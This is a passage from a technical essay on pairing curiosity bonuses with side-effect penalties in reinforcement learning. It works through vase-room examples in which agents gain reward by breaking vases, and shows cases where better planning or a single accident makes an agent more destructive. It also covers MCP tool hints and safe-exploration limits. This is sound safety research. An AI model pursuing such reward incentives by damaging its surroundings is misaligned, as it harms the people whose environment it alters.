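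Golden's planner, PUCCINI, raises a different problem because it can act before it knows whether an action will work. Most planners for agents with incomplete information require the agent to know in advance that an action will succeed. Golden argues that agents often can't know this, and that the requirement would prevent an agent from checking a safe's combination by dialling it. PUCCINI can assume that a condition holds, act, and then verify the assumption.

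The verification has to be an observation. Suppose the agent wants to compress the file "aips.tex" by running a command that compresses everything in the directory "papers". This works only if the file is in that directory. The agent can check by listing the directory before or after it runs the command, as long as nothing moves the file in between. Moving the file into the directory afterwards would not help, because the file would still be uncompressed.

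This requirement ensures that the agent knows whether it achieved its goal, but doesn't limit the damage if the assumption was false. If "aips.tex" was somewhere else, the agent has compressed every file in the directory except the one it wanted. Golden recognises that gathering information first is often useful for avoiding dangerous mistakes, and gives the example of a safe with an alarm.

### Safe requests on the web and hints on tools

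HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request pages, has a similar label. Its 2022 standard, RFC 9110, defines a request method as *safe* if its meaning is essentially read-only. GET, which fetches a page, is safe, while POST, PUT and DELETE are not. The distinction lets search engines and other automated programs follow links with little risk of causing harm.

The definition covers what the program requests, not everything the server does in response. RFC 9110 allows a server to record a safe request in a log, and it recognizes that following an advertisement may charge the advertiser's account. The protocol also does not stop a badly designed site from deleting a page in response to a GET request. The standard makes the site's owner responsible for preventing this. If the owner does not, a program that follows every link may delete much of the site's content while only trying to read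 it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects language models to external tools such as databases and email. A tool's provider can attach a *read-only hint* to indicate that the tool does not modify its environment. For a tool that does, a *destructive hint* indicates whether its updates may destroy something or only add. By default, a tool without hints counts as one that may make destructive changes.

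The protocol does not enforce these hints. According to the November 2025 version of the specification, they may not describe a tool's behaviour faithfully, and applications are to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An application can use the hints to decide when to ask the user for permission, but a mislabelled tool will still do whatever its code does. Enforcement has to come from elsewhere. For example, a tool that uses a read-only database account cannot delete a table, however the tool is labelled.

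The destructive hint also differs from the measures used in impact penalties. A tool that posts a message only adds something, so its provider could reasonably mark it as non-destructive. But the agent cannot make people forget a message they have read. Relative reachability could penalize the post as irreversible if the description of the world included what people know.

### The traces that reading leaves

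Even a correctly labelled read can change something. Web servers record requests, file systems may record when someone last opened a file, and many mail programs mark a message as read once it has been displayed. The server's log entry rarely matters, but the mark on the message may matter more, because the inbox's owner might use unread messages as a to-do list. An agent that only looks through the inbox could therefore cause the owner to miss an appointment.

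Sometimes an agent changes files so that it can read them. Suppose someone keeps old mail in 40 compressed files of 50 megabytes each, and each file expands to 200 megabytes. An agent that searches the mail by expanding them all uses another 6 gigabytes of disk space. If it expands one file at a time and compresses it again before opening the next, it needs at most about 150 extra megabytes. It makes 80 changes, although every file ends up as it was. An agent that expanded the files in memory would not have to alter them.

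Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, anticipated this kind of mess. They wanted the softbot to be "tidy", restoring the world as closely as possible to its original state, for example by recompressing files after a search. They acknowledged that their ideas about safety were preliminary and not yet implemented.

An agent can also reduce these traces by not looking twice. XII keeps a record of where its knowledge is complete. After listing every file in a directory, for instance, it need not list the directory again until something changes. The record was meant to save time, but it also avoids commands that might have left traces. Golden and colleagues tested the softbot with and without this record on 22 problems that involved finding and moving files, 13 of which had solutions. It executed 55 steps with the record and 724 without, even though it ran out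 of time on eight problems without the record. In a typical file search, the record eliminated 22 redundant commands.

### Measuring where the bonus comes from

Anyone who can log the world part can measure how much of an agent's bonus comes from changing it. The log should record w before and after every step, along with the bonus for that step. In a simulator, this means saving the relevant variables. On a computer, it might mean saving a checksum of each file and a copy of the database. The agent does not need access to the log, so the measurement can include things it cannot see. The basic result is

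share = bonus earned on steps that changed w / total bonus

If the world also changes on its own, the program should count only changes that would not have happened if it had done nothing at that step.

Suppose the ten cells of the example room form a row, with a vase beside cell 10 and the dial somewhere along the way. The agent starts in cell 1, which it has already counted once. It walks to cell 10 in nine steps, breaks the vase, and walks back in another nine. The table gives the results for three bonuses with β = 1. As in the earlier surprisal example, the agent earns 3 bits from the dial, 5 bits from the vase and nothing from walking.

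| Bonus | Total | Share earned on the step that broke the vase | Share earned from that step onwards | Share lost if the agent does nothing instead of breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of full states | 19.0 | 5% | 53% | 15% |
| Count of positions | 16.1 | 4% | 44% | 0% |
| Surprisal | 8 bits | 63% | 63% | 63% |

The basic share detects the problem with surprisal but hardly distinguishes between the two counts. When the agent counts full states, most of the reward for breaking the vase comes on the walk back, from steps that change nothing. When it counts positions, the 4% is what it would have earned for spending another step in cell 10.

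Adding up everything the agent earns after the breakage makes the opposite error, because it includes bonuses the agent would have earned anyway. The last column avoids both errors by using a rerun of the episode in which a no-op replaces the action that changed w and the other actions stay the same. With the vase intact, the bonus from counting full states is 16.1 instead of 19.0, so breaking the vase was worth 2.9, or 15% of the original total.

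## Bonus and penalty in one reward

A designer who wants an agent to be curious and also to leave the vases whole can give it a bonus for novelty and a penalty for side effects in the same reward:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus − λ × penalty

The agent maximises the total reward, so if the task reward is the same either way, it will break a vase whenever it expects the extra bonus to exceed the penalty. That choice depends only on the ratio of λ to β. In the earlier walk to cell 10 and back, breaking the vase added 2.9β to the bonus of an agent that counts full states. The relative reachability penalty for a first broken vase is 0.5λ, so a λ above 5.8β would have protected it. An agent with more than that walk's 19 steps can visit more new states after the breakage, so the designer needs a larger λ to stop it.

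### Where the two terms meet

The table compares the four kinds of bonus with state difference, undiscounted relative reachability and AUP. "Opposed" means the agent gets both a bonus and a penalty for the same change.

| Bonus | State difference | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based | Depends on the variable: opposed on drawer and vases for full states, no overlap for positions | Depends on the variable: opposed on vases for full states, no overlap for positions | Depends on the variable: opposed on vases and slightly on the drawer for full states, little overlap for positions |
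| Prediction-error | Opposed on changes the model cannot predict | Opposed on vases | Opposed on vases, sometimes on the dial |
| Information-gain | Depends on the prior: opposed while the agent is unsure what a change will do | Depends on the prior: opposed while the agent is unsure whether vases break | Depends on the prior and the auxiliary tasks, sometimes opposed on the dial |
| Change-based | Opposed on every change in the list | Opposed on vases, no overlap on the drawer | Opposed on vases, slightly on the drawer |

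The dial appears only in the AUP column because the other two penalties never apply to reading it. The AUP entries assume that some auxiliary tasks involve the drawer and the vases.

### None of the vases or all four

When the bonus and penalty oppose each other, the outcome depends on their weights. Suppose the agent earns β only on its first visit to each full state. Suppose also that it has time to visit every state it can reach, doesn't discount the future, and incurs the relative reachability penalty once, when it breaks a vase.

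Each broken vase gives the agent 20 new states to visit. Breaking k vases therefore changes its total reward by

20kβ − λ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)

The table gives the result for λ = 60β.

| Vases broken | Extra bonus | Penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20β | 30β | −10β |
| 2 | 40β | 45β | −5β |
| 3 | 60β | 52.5β | 7.5β |
| 4 | 80β | 56.25β | 23.75β |

Every vase adds the same bonus, but the penalty for each is half the penalty for the one before, so the best plan is to break either none or all four. Breaking all four is better when 80β exceeds 0.9375λ, that is, when λ is below about 85β.

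An agent that considers only the next vase compares 20β with 0.5λ, so it leaves the first vase alone once λ is above 40β. When λ is between 40β and 85β, this agent breaks nothing, while an agent that plans the whole episode breaks every vase. Better planning makes the second agent more destructive because it can accept a net loss in reward on the first two vases to gain more from the others.

An accident can have a similar effect. With λ = 100β, an agent that finds all the vases whole has no reason to break any. But if it breaks one by mistake, it has incurred the largest penalty, and breaking the other three would earn 60β for a further penalty of 43.75β. λ would have to be above 320β to protect the last vase after the other three have broken.

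The falling penalty causes this problem. With state difference and the stepwise baseline, by contrast, every change to the drawer or a vase incurs a penalty of λ and gives the agent ten new states. Once λ is above 10β, the penalty outweighs the bonus for both kinds of change, however far ahead the agent plans. A λ this high protects the vases but also removes the incentive to open the drawer.

AUP can even penalize the agent more for each later vase it breaks. Suppose the only auxiliary tasks are to hand over each of the four vases, and all four are equally easy. Breaking the first vase destroys a quarter of what the agent could achieve, so the scaled penalty is 0.25λ. The second destroys a third of what remains, so the penalty rises to λ/3, then to λ/2 for the third and λ for the fourth. At λ = 50β, the agent would break two vases and stop.

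Many training schedules start with λ low relative to β. Caron and colleagues describe a bonus weight that can shrink over time, since a persistent bonus may bias the finished policy. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues started with a low λ and raised it during training. If λ rose steadily from β to 100β in the example room, breaking all four vases would remain the better plan for about the first 85% of the increase. Although the final weights would be safe, the agent would have had an incentive to break the vases for most of its training.

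### When knocking over a vase teaches the agent something

Information gain needs a smaller penalty because the agent runs out of things to learn. If the four vases are either all fragile or all tough, and the agent considers both equally likely, only the first knock is informative. The agent earns β for that knock, and its expected penalty is 0.25λ because the vase breaks half the time. The bonus exceeds the expected penalty when λ is below 4β. When λ is above 4β, the agent leaves the vases alone and still earns 3β for reading the dial.

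This threshold depends on the agent's prior beliefs. An agent that is 90% sure the vases are fragile gains only 0.47 bits and expects a penalty of 0.45λ, so the knock is worthwhile only when λ is below about 1.04β. If it is 90% sure they are tough, it gains the same 0.47 bits but expects a penalty of 0.05λ, and the threshold rises to about 9.4β. The penalty therefore makes the agent favour experiments on objects it expects to survive. This is sensible if its beliefs are accurate, but an agent that wrongly thinks vases are tough will be too willing to test them.

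When the bonus depends on a count of positions, breaking a vase adds no bonus, so it isn't worthwhile at any positive λ. The exception is still a vase that blocks the way to an unvisited cell. Protecting that vase requires λ above 2β.

### Rewarding and penalizing the same change

A change-based bonus and an impact penalty may both depend on the size of the same change. If both equal D, the reward from the two terms is

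βD − λD = (β − λ)D

The agent still seeks change when β is larger than λ, but with a weaker incentive, and it avoids change when λ is larger. A single term with one weight could produce the same behaviour.

Real bonuses only partly cancel the penalty because they also depend on novelty. Suppose opening or shutting the drawer has size 1 in both RIDE's bonus and a stepwise state difference penalty, and the penalty's weight λ is half the bonus's weight β. RIDE divides its bonus by √N, where N counts the agent's visits to the resulting state, while the penalty stays constant. The net reward for a change is therefore positive on the first three visits, zero on the fourth, and negative after that, which permits a little play with the drawer but discourages endless repetition.

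The bonus also rewards changes that the penalty doesn't cover. If the penalty's list leaves out the rug, dragging the rug earns the full β, while an equally large change to a vase earns β − λ. This gives the agent a reason to look for changes the designer forgot to list. Raising λ would strengthen the preference for unlisted changes over listed ones without protecting the rug.

But a change the penalty doesn't measure may be harmless. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) describes another "impact" reward, this one for indoor robots. As with RIDE's reward, an agent can earn it by walking to a new viewpoint. If a penalty covered only the furniture, it would cancel some of the reward for moving furniture and leave the reward for looking around.

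Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, derive a curiosity reward and a side-effect penalty that agree with each other. They train a function h that tends to rise over time in the experience of an agent acting at random. Random actions often break vases and never mend them, so states with more broken vases have a higher h. The penalty is proportional to any rise in h. The curiosity reward is the fall in h, which encourages the agent to reach states that random actions seldom reach. An agent would lose reward under both terms for breaking a vase and could earn curiosity reward for mending one.

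Rahaman and colleagues tested h in a grid of seven by seven cells where a vase disappears when the agent walks into it. The value of h stayed constant as the agent moved and rose by roughly the same amount each time a vase broke. Unlike the relative reachability penalty, a penalty based on h would therefore not shrink for later vases. When they added a clock to the state, however, h also tracked the clock, so the penalty would have applied even when the agent just let time pass.

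This curiosity reward would do little in the example room, because the agent has nothing to mend and looking at the dial leaves h unchanged. The reward avoids a conflict with the penalty partly because it excludes most of the novelty that other bonuses reward. Rahaman and colleagues write that the penalized reward could include an exploration bonus, but in their main experiments they measure h along random paths and do not train an agent on both terms.

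### Curiosity with a penalty on contact force

Few experiments appear to train one agent with both a curiosity bonus and a penalty for its effects. The closest is in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) trained a five-fingered robot hand with 20 motors, in simulation and in reality, on the sum of a task reward, a surprise bonus and an "impact" penalty.

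"Impact" here means the increase in the force sensed at a fingertip from one time step to the next. The penalty stays small for gentle increases and grows quickly above about 2 newtons. With the paper's settings, a rise of 5 newtons in one step brings a penalty of about 5.0, but the same rise spread over five steps brings a total penalty of about 0.6.

They compared two kinds of surprise. *Dynamics-based surprise* rewards errors in predicting the robot's next state, which consists of its joint positions, joint velocities and sense of touch. *Penalty-based surprise* rewards errors in predicting the penalty. The robot can earn this second bonus only from contact that incurs some penalty, and the bonus shrinks as the penalty grows.

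Without a task reward, robots trained on dynamics-based surprise alone typically reached a maximum impact of 5 to 15 newtons per attempt. With the penalty added, the range fell to 0 to 5 newtons for both kinds of surprise. The dynamics-based robots now explored interesting hand positions but made little contact with the block. In terms of the example room, the penalty shifted their curiosity from the world part to the agent part.

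The next task was to press the block with more than 5 newtons. The researchers ran each method five times in simulation.

| What the robot was trained on | Ordinary block | Fragile block |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Learnt quickly, with high impact | Did not learn |
| Task reward and penalty | Avoided contact and did not learn | Less effective than with penalty-based surprise |
| The same, with dynamics-based surprise | Did not learn | Less effective than with penalty-based surprise |
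| The same, with penalty-based surprise | Learnt as quickly as without the penalty, with low impact | Learnt effectively |

The fragile block broke if the impact exceeded 3 newtons, which ended the attempt with a reward of −0.5. Pressing it successfully earned 5. Robots trained only on the task reward broke the block a few times and then learnt to avoid it. On the real hand, with three runs per method and a foam block, penalty-based surprise again worked best.

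These results show that a penalty alone can stop an agent from exploring, and that a suitable curiosity bonus can restore exploration without restoring the damage. Huang and colleagues made the robot curious about the quantity they wanted it to control. This choice mattered because the robot could earn a bonus for dynamics-based surprise without doing the task.

The penalty doesn't cover side effects in general, though. A robot could slowly push a vase off a table and incur little penalty because the contact force is low, but it would be penalized for striking a wall that didn't move. The fragile block tests whether the robot can avoid damaging the object it has to handle, not its surroundings.

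### Limits on harm during exploration

A designer can also set a limit that the bonus cannot outweigh. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) rewarded agents for visiting places where their model was uncertain, as long as the expected cost of an episode stayed below a fixed limit. The agent had to satisfy this limit under every model consistent with the data. It explored for a fixed number of episodes before pursuing the task reward.

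The method keeps expected costs within the limit in every episode with high probability if certain assumptions about the world hold. It also needs at least one policy that is safe from the start. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) makes a similar assumption because an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings cannot reliably avoid every violation.

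On two simple control problems, the cautious agents never broke the safety limits while learning, but a version that relied on its average model, without the worst-case check, did. Caution also lowered the final task reward. For harder tasks with camera images, As and colleagues first let the agent collect 200,000 steps of data with no safety requirement. It then violated the limits much less than earlier methods did. On three tasks with rare rewards, it also did substantially better than an agent that sought only the task reward.

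This is good evidence that curiosity and a safety limit can work together. But the designer specified what counted toward the limit, such as 1 for each collision, so the experiments did not test whether the agent could avoid side effects the designer had not listed.

In the example room, a limit of less than 0.5 on lost reachability would protect every vase, whatever the value of β. If the agent also assumed the worst plausible case, it would treat the vases as fragile until it had evidence that they weren't, so it would never knock one over to find out, even if they were all tough.

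*CDE*, a recent method for language models, combines curiosity with a different kind of penalty, a negative reward for wrong answers. It caps the curiosity bonus at a fraction of the original reward, so the bonus cannot make the reward for a wrong answer positive. A similar cap at each step would not protect the vases from an agent that counts full states. It would limit the bonus for breaking a vase, but the agent earns most of its bonus afterwards, by walking around in new states without penalty.

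*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two agents that differ only in the weight of an "intrinsic penalty", which is either zero or a fortieth of the reward for success. The penalty broadened exploration during training. The paper measures repeated observations, revisited places and actions the environment doesn't allow. These are signs of wasted effort, so the result doesn't show whether the agent left its surroundings in order.

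### Four ways to redesign the bonus

A designer can stop rewarding unwanted changes instead of raising λ until the penalty outweighs the bonus. The table shows what the agent could still earn in the example room under each of four redesigns.

| Redesign | Reading the dial | Opening the drawer | Testing a vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the agent part | Only the bonus for entering the cell | No bonus | No bonus |
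| Pay only while the world part is unchanged | Bonus | No bonus | No bonus |
| Pay for information but protect the fact in question | Bonus | Depends on the question | Depends on the question |
| Allow changes that the agent undoes | Bonus | Bonus, if it shuts the drawer | No bonus |

*Counting only the agent part* is the simplest option. The agent has no reason to break a vase unless the vase is in its way, but it also has no reason to find out what objects do, which is a serious loss in worlds with keys and doors. In a small grid world where Parisi and colleagues compared bonuses, a count of states already favoured walking into the corners over picking up the key. A count of positions would give no bonus for picking up the key, so the agent would have to pick it up by chance before it could earn anything in the next room.

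*Giving the bonus only while the world part is unchanged* lets the designer use a richer bonus, such as surprise or information gain. But if the program withholds the bonus only on steps that change something, an agent that counts full states loses little. It still receives 18β after each broken vase, down from 20β, and the λ needed to protect the vases falls only from about 85β to 77β.

A stricter program would give the bonus only while the room is exactly as the agent found it. Breaking a vase, even by accident, would then end the bonus for the rest of the episode and leave the agent no incentive to read the dial. The program could instead apply the counterfactual test to each observation, but it would need a model of the original room. In every version, the agent gives up what it could learn by experimenting.

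A bonus that rewards only observation may still fail to reward useful observation. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine that may or may not sound an alarm one day. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine and learn whether it will, after which the display stays off, or keep the display active and watch random digits and colours. They prove that with a particular count-based bonus and at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection.

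*Paying for information but protecting the fact in question* avoids that distraction by rewarding the answer to a chosen question. It borrows the idea behind Golden's *hands-off* annotation. An agent that has to find out whether the drawer is open can look at it but cannot move it. The agent must forgo any answer it can get only by changing the protected fact.

The protection depends on how the designer words the question. An agent that has to find out whether a particular vase is whole must leave it whole, but one that has to find out whether the vases are fragile can break one, since the others are as fragile as before. The rule also doesn't protect objects that the question doesn't mention, so the designer would still need a penalty to protect those.

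*Allowing changes that the agent undoes* lets the agent learn more than the other three do when most useful experiments are reversible. The agent can open the drawer, look inside and shut it again. Undiscounted relative reachability already permits this but doesn't require the agent to shut the drawer. *Learning to Undo* (2025) uses a related penalty of λ(1 − Φ), where Φ is the agent's estimate of how reversible an action is.

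*When to Ask for Help* (2022) gives the agent a constant reward in irreversible states, set below the lowest reward it could get elsewhere. When the agent asks for help, a person resets the environment and labels which of the agent's recent states were reversible. If the constant also replaced the curiosity bonus, the agent could not gain reward from novelty after breaking a vase. But it would also lose nothing more by breaking other vases while it waited for help.

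The agent gives up learning anything that requires an irreversible change, such as how a particular vase breaks. Before making a change, it also has to know whether it can undo it. An agent that learns this from its own experience may first have to make some irreversible changes.
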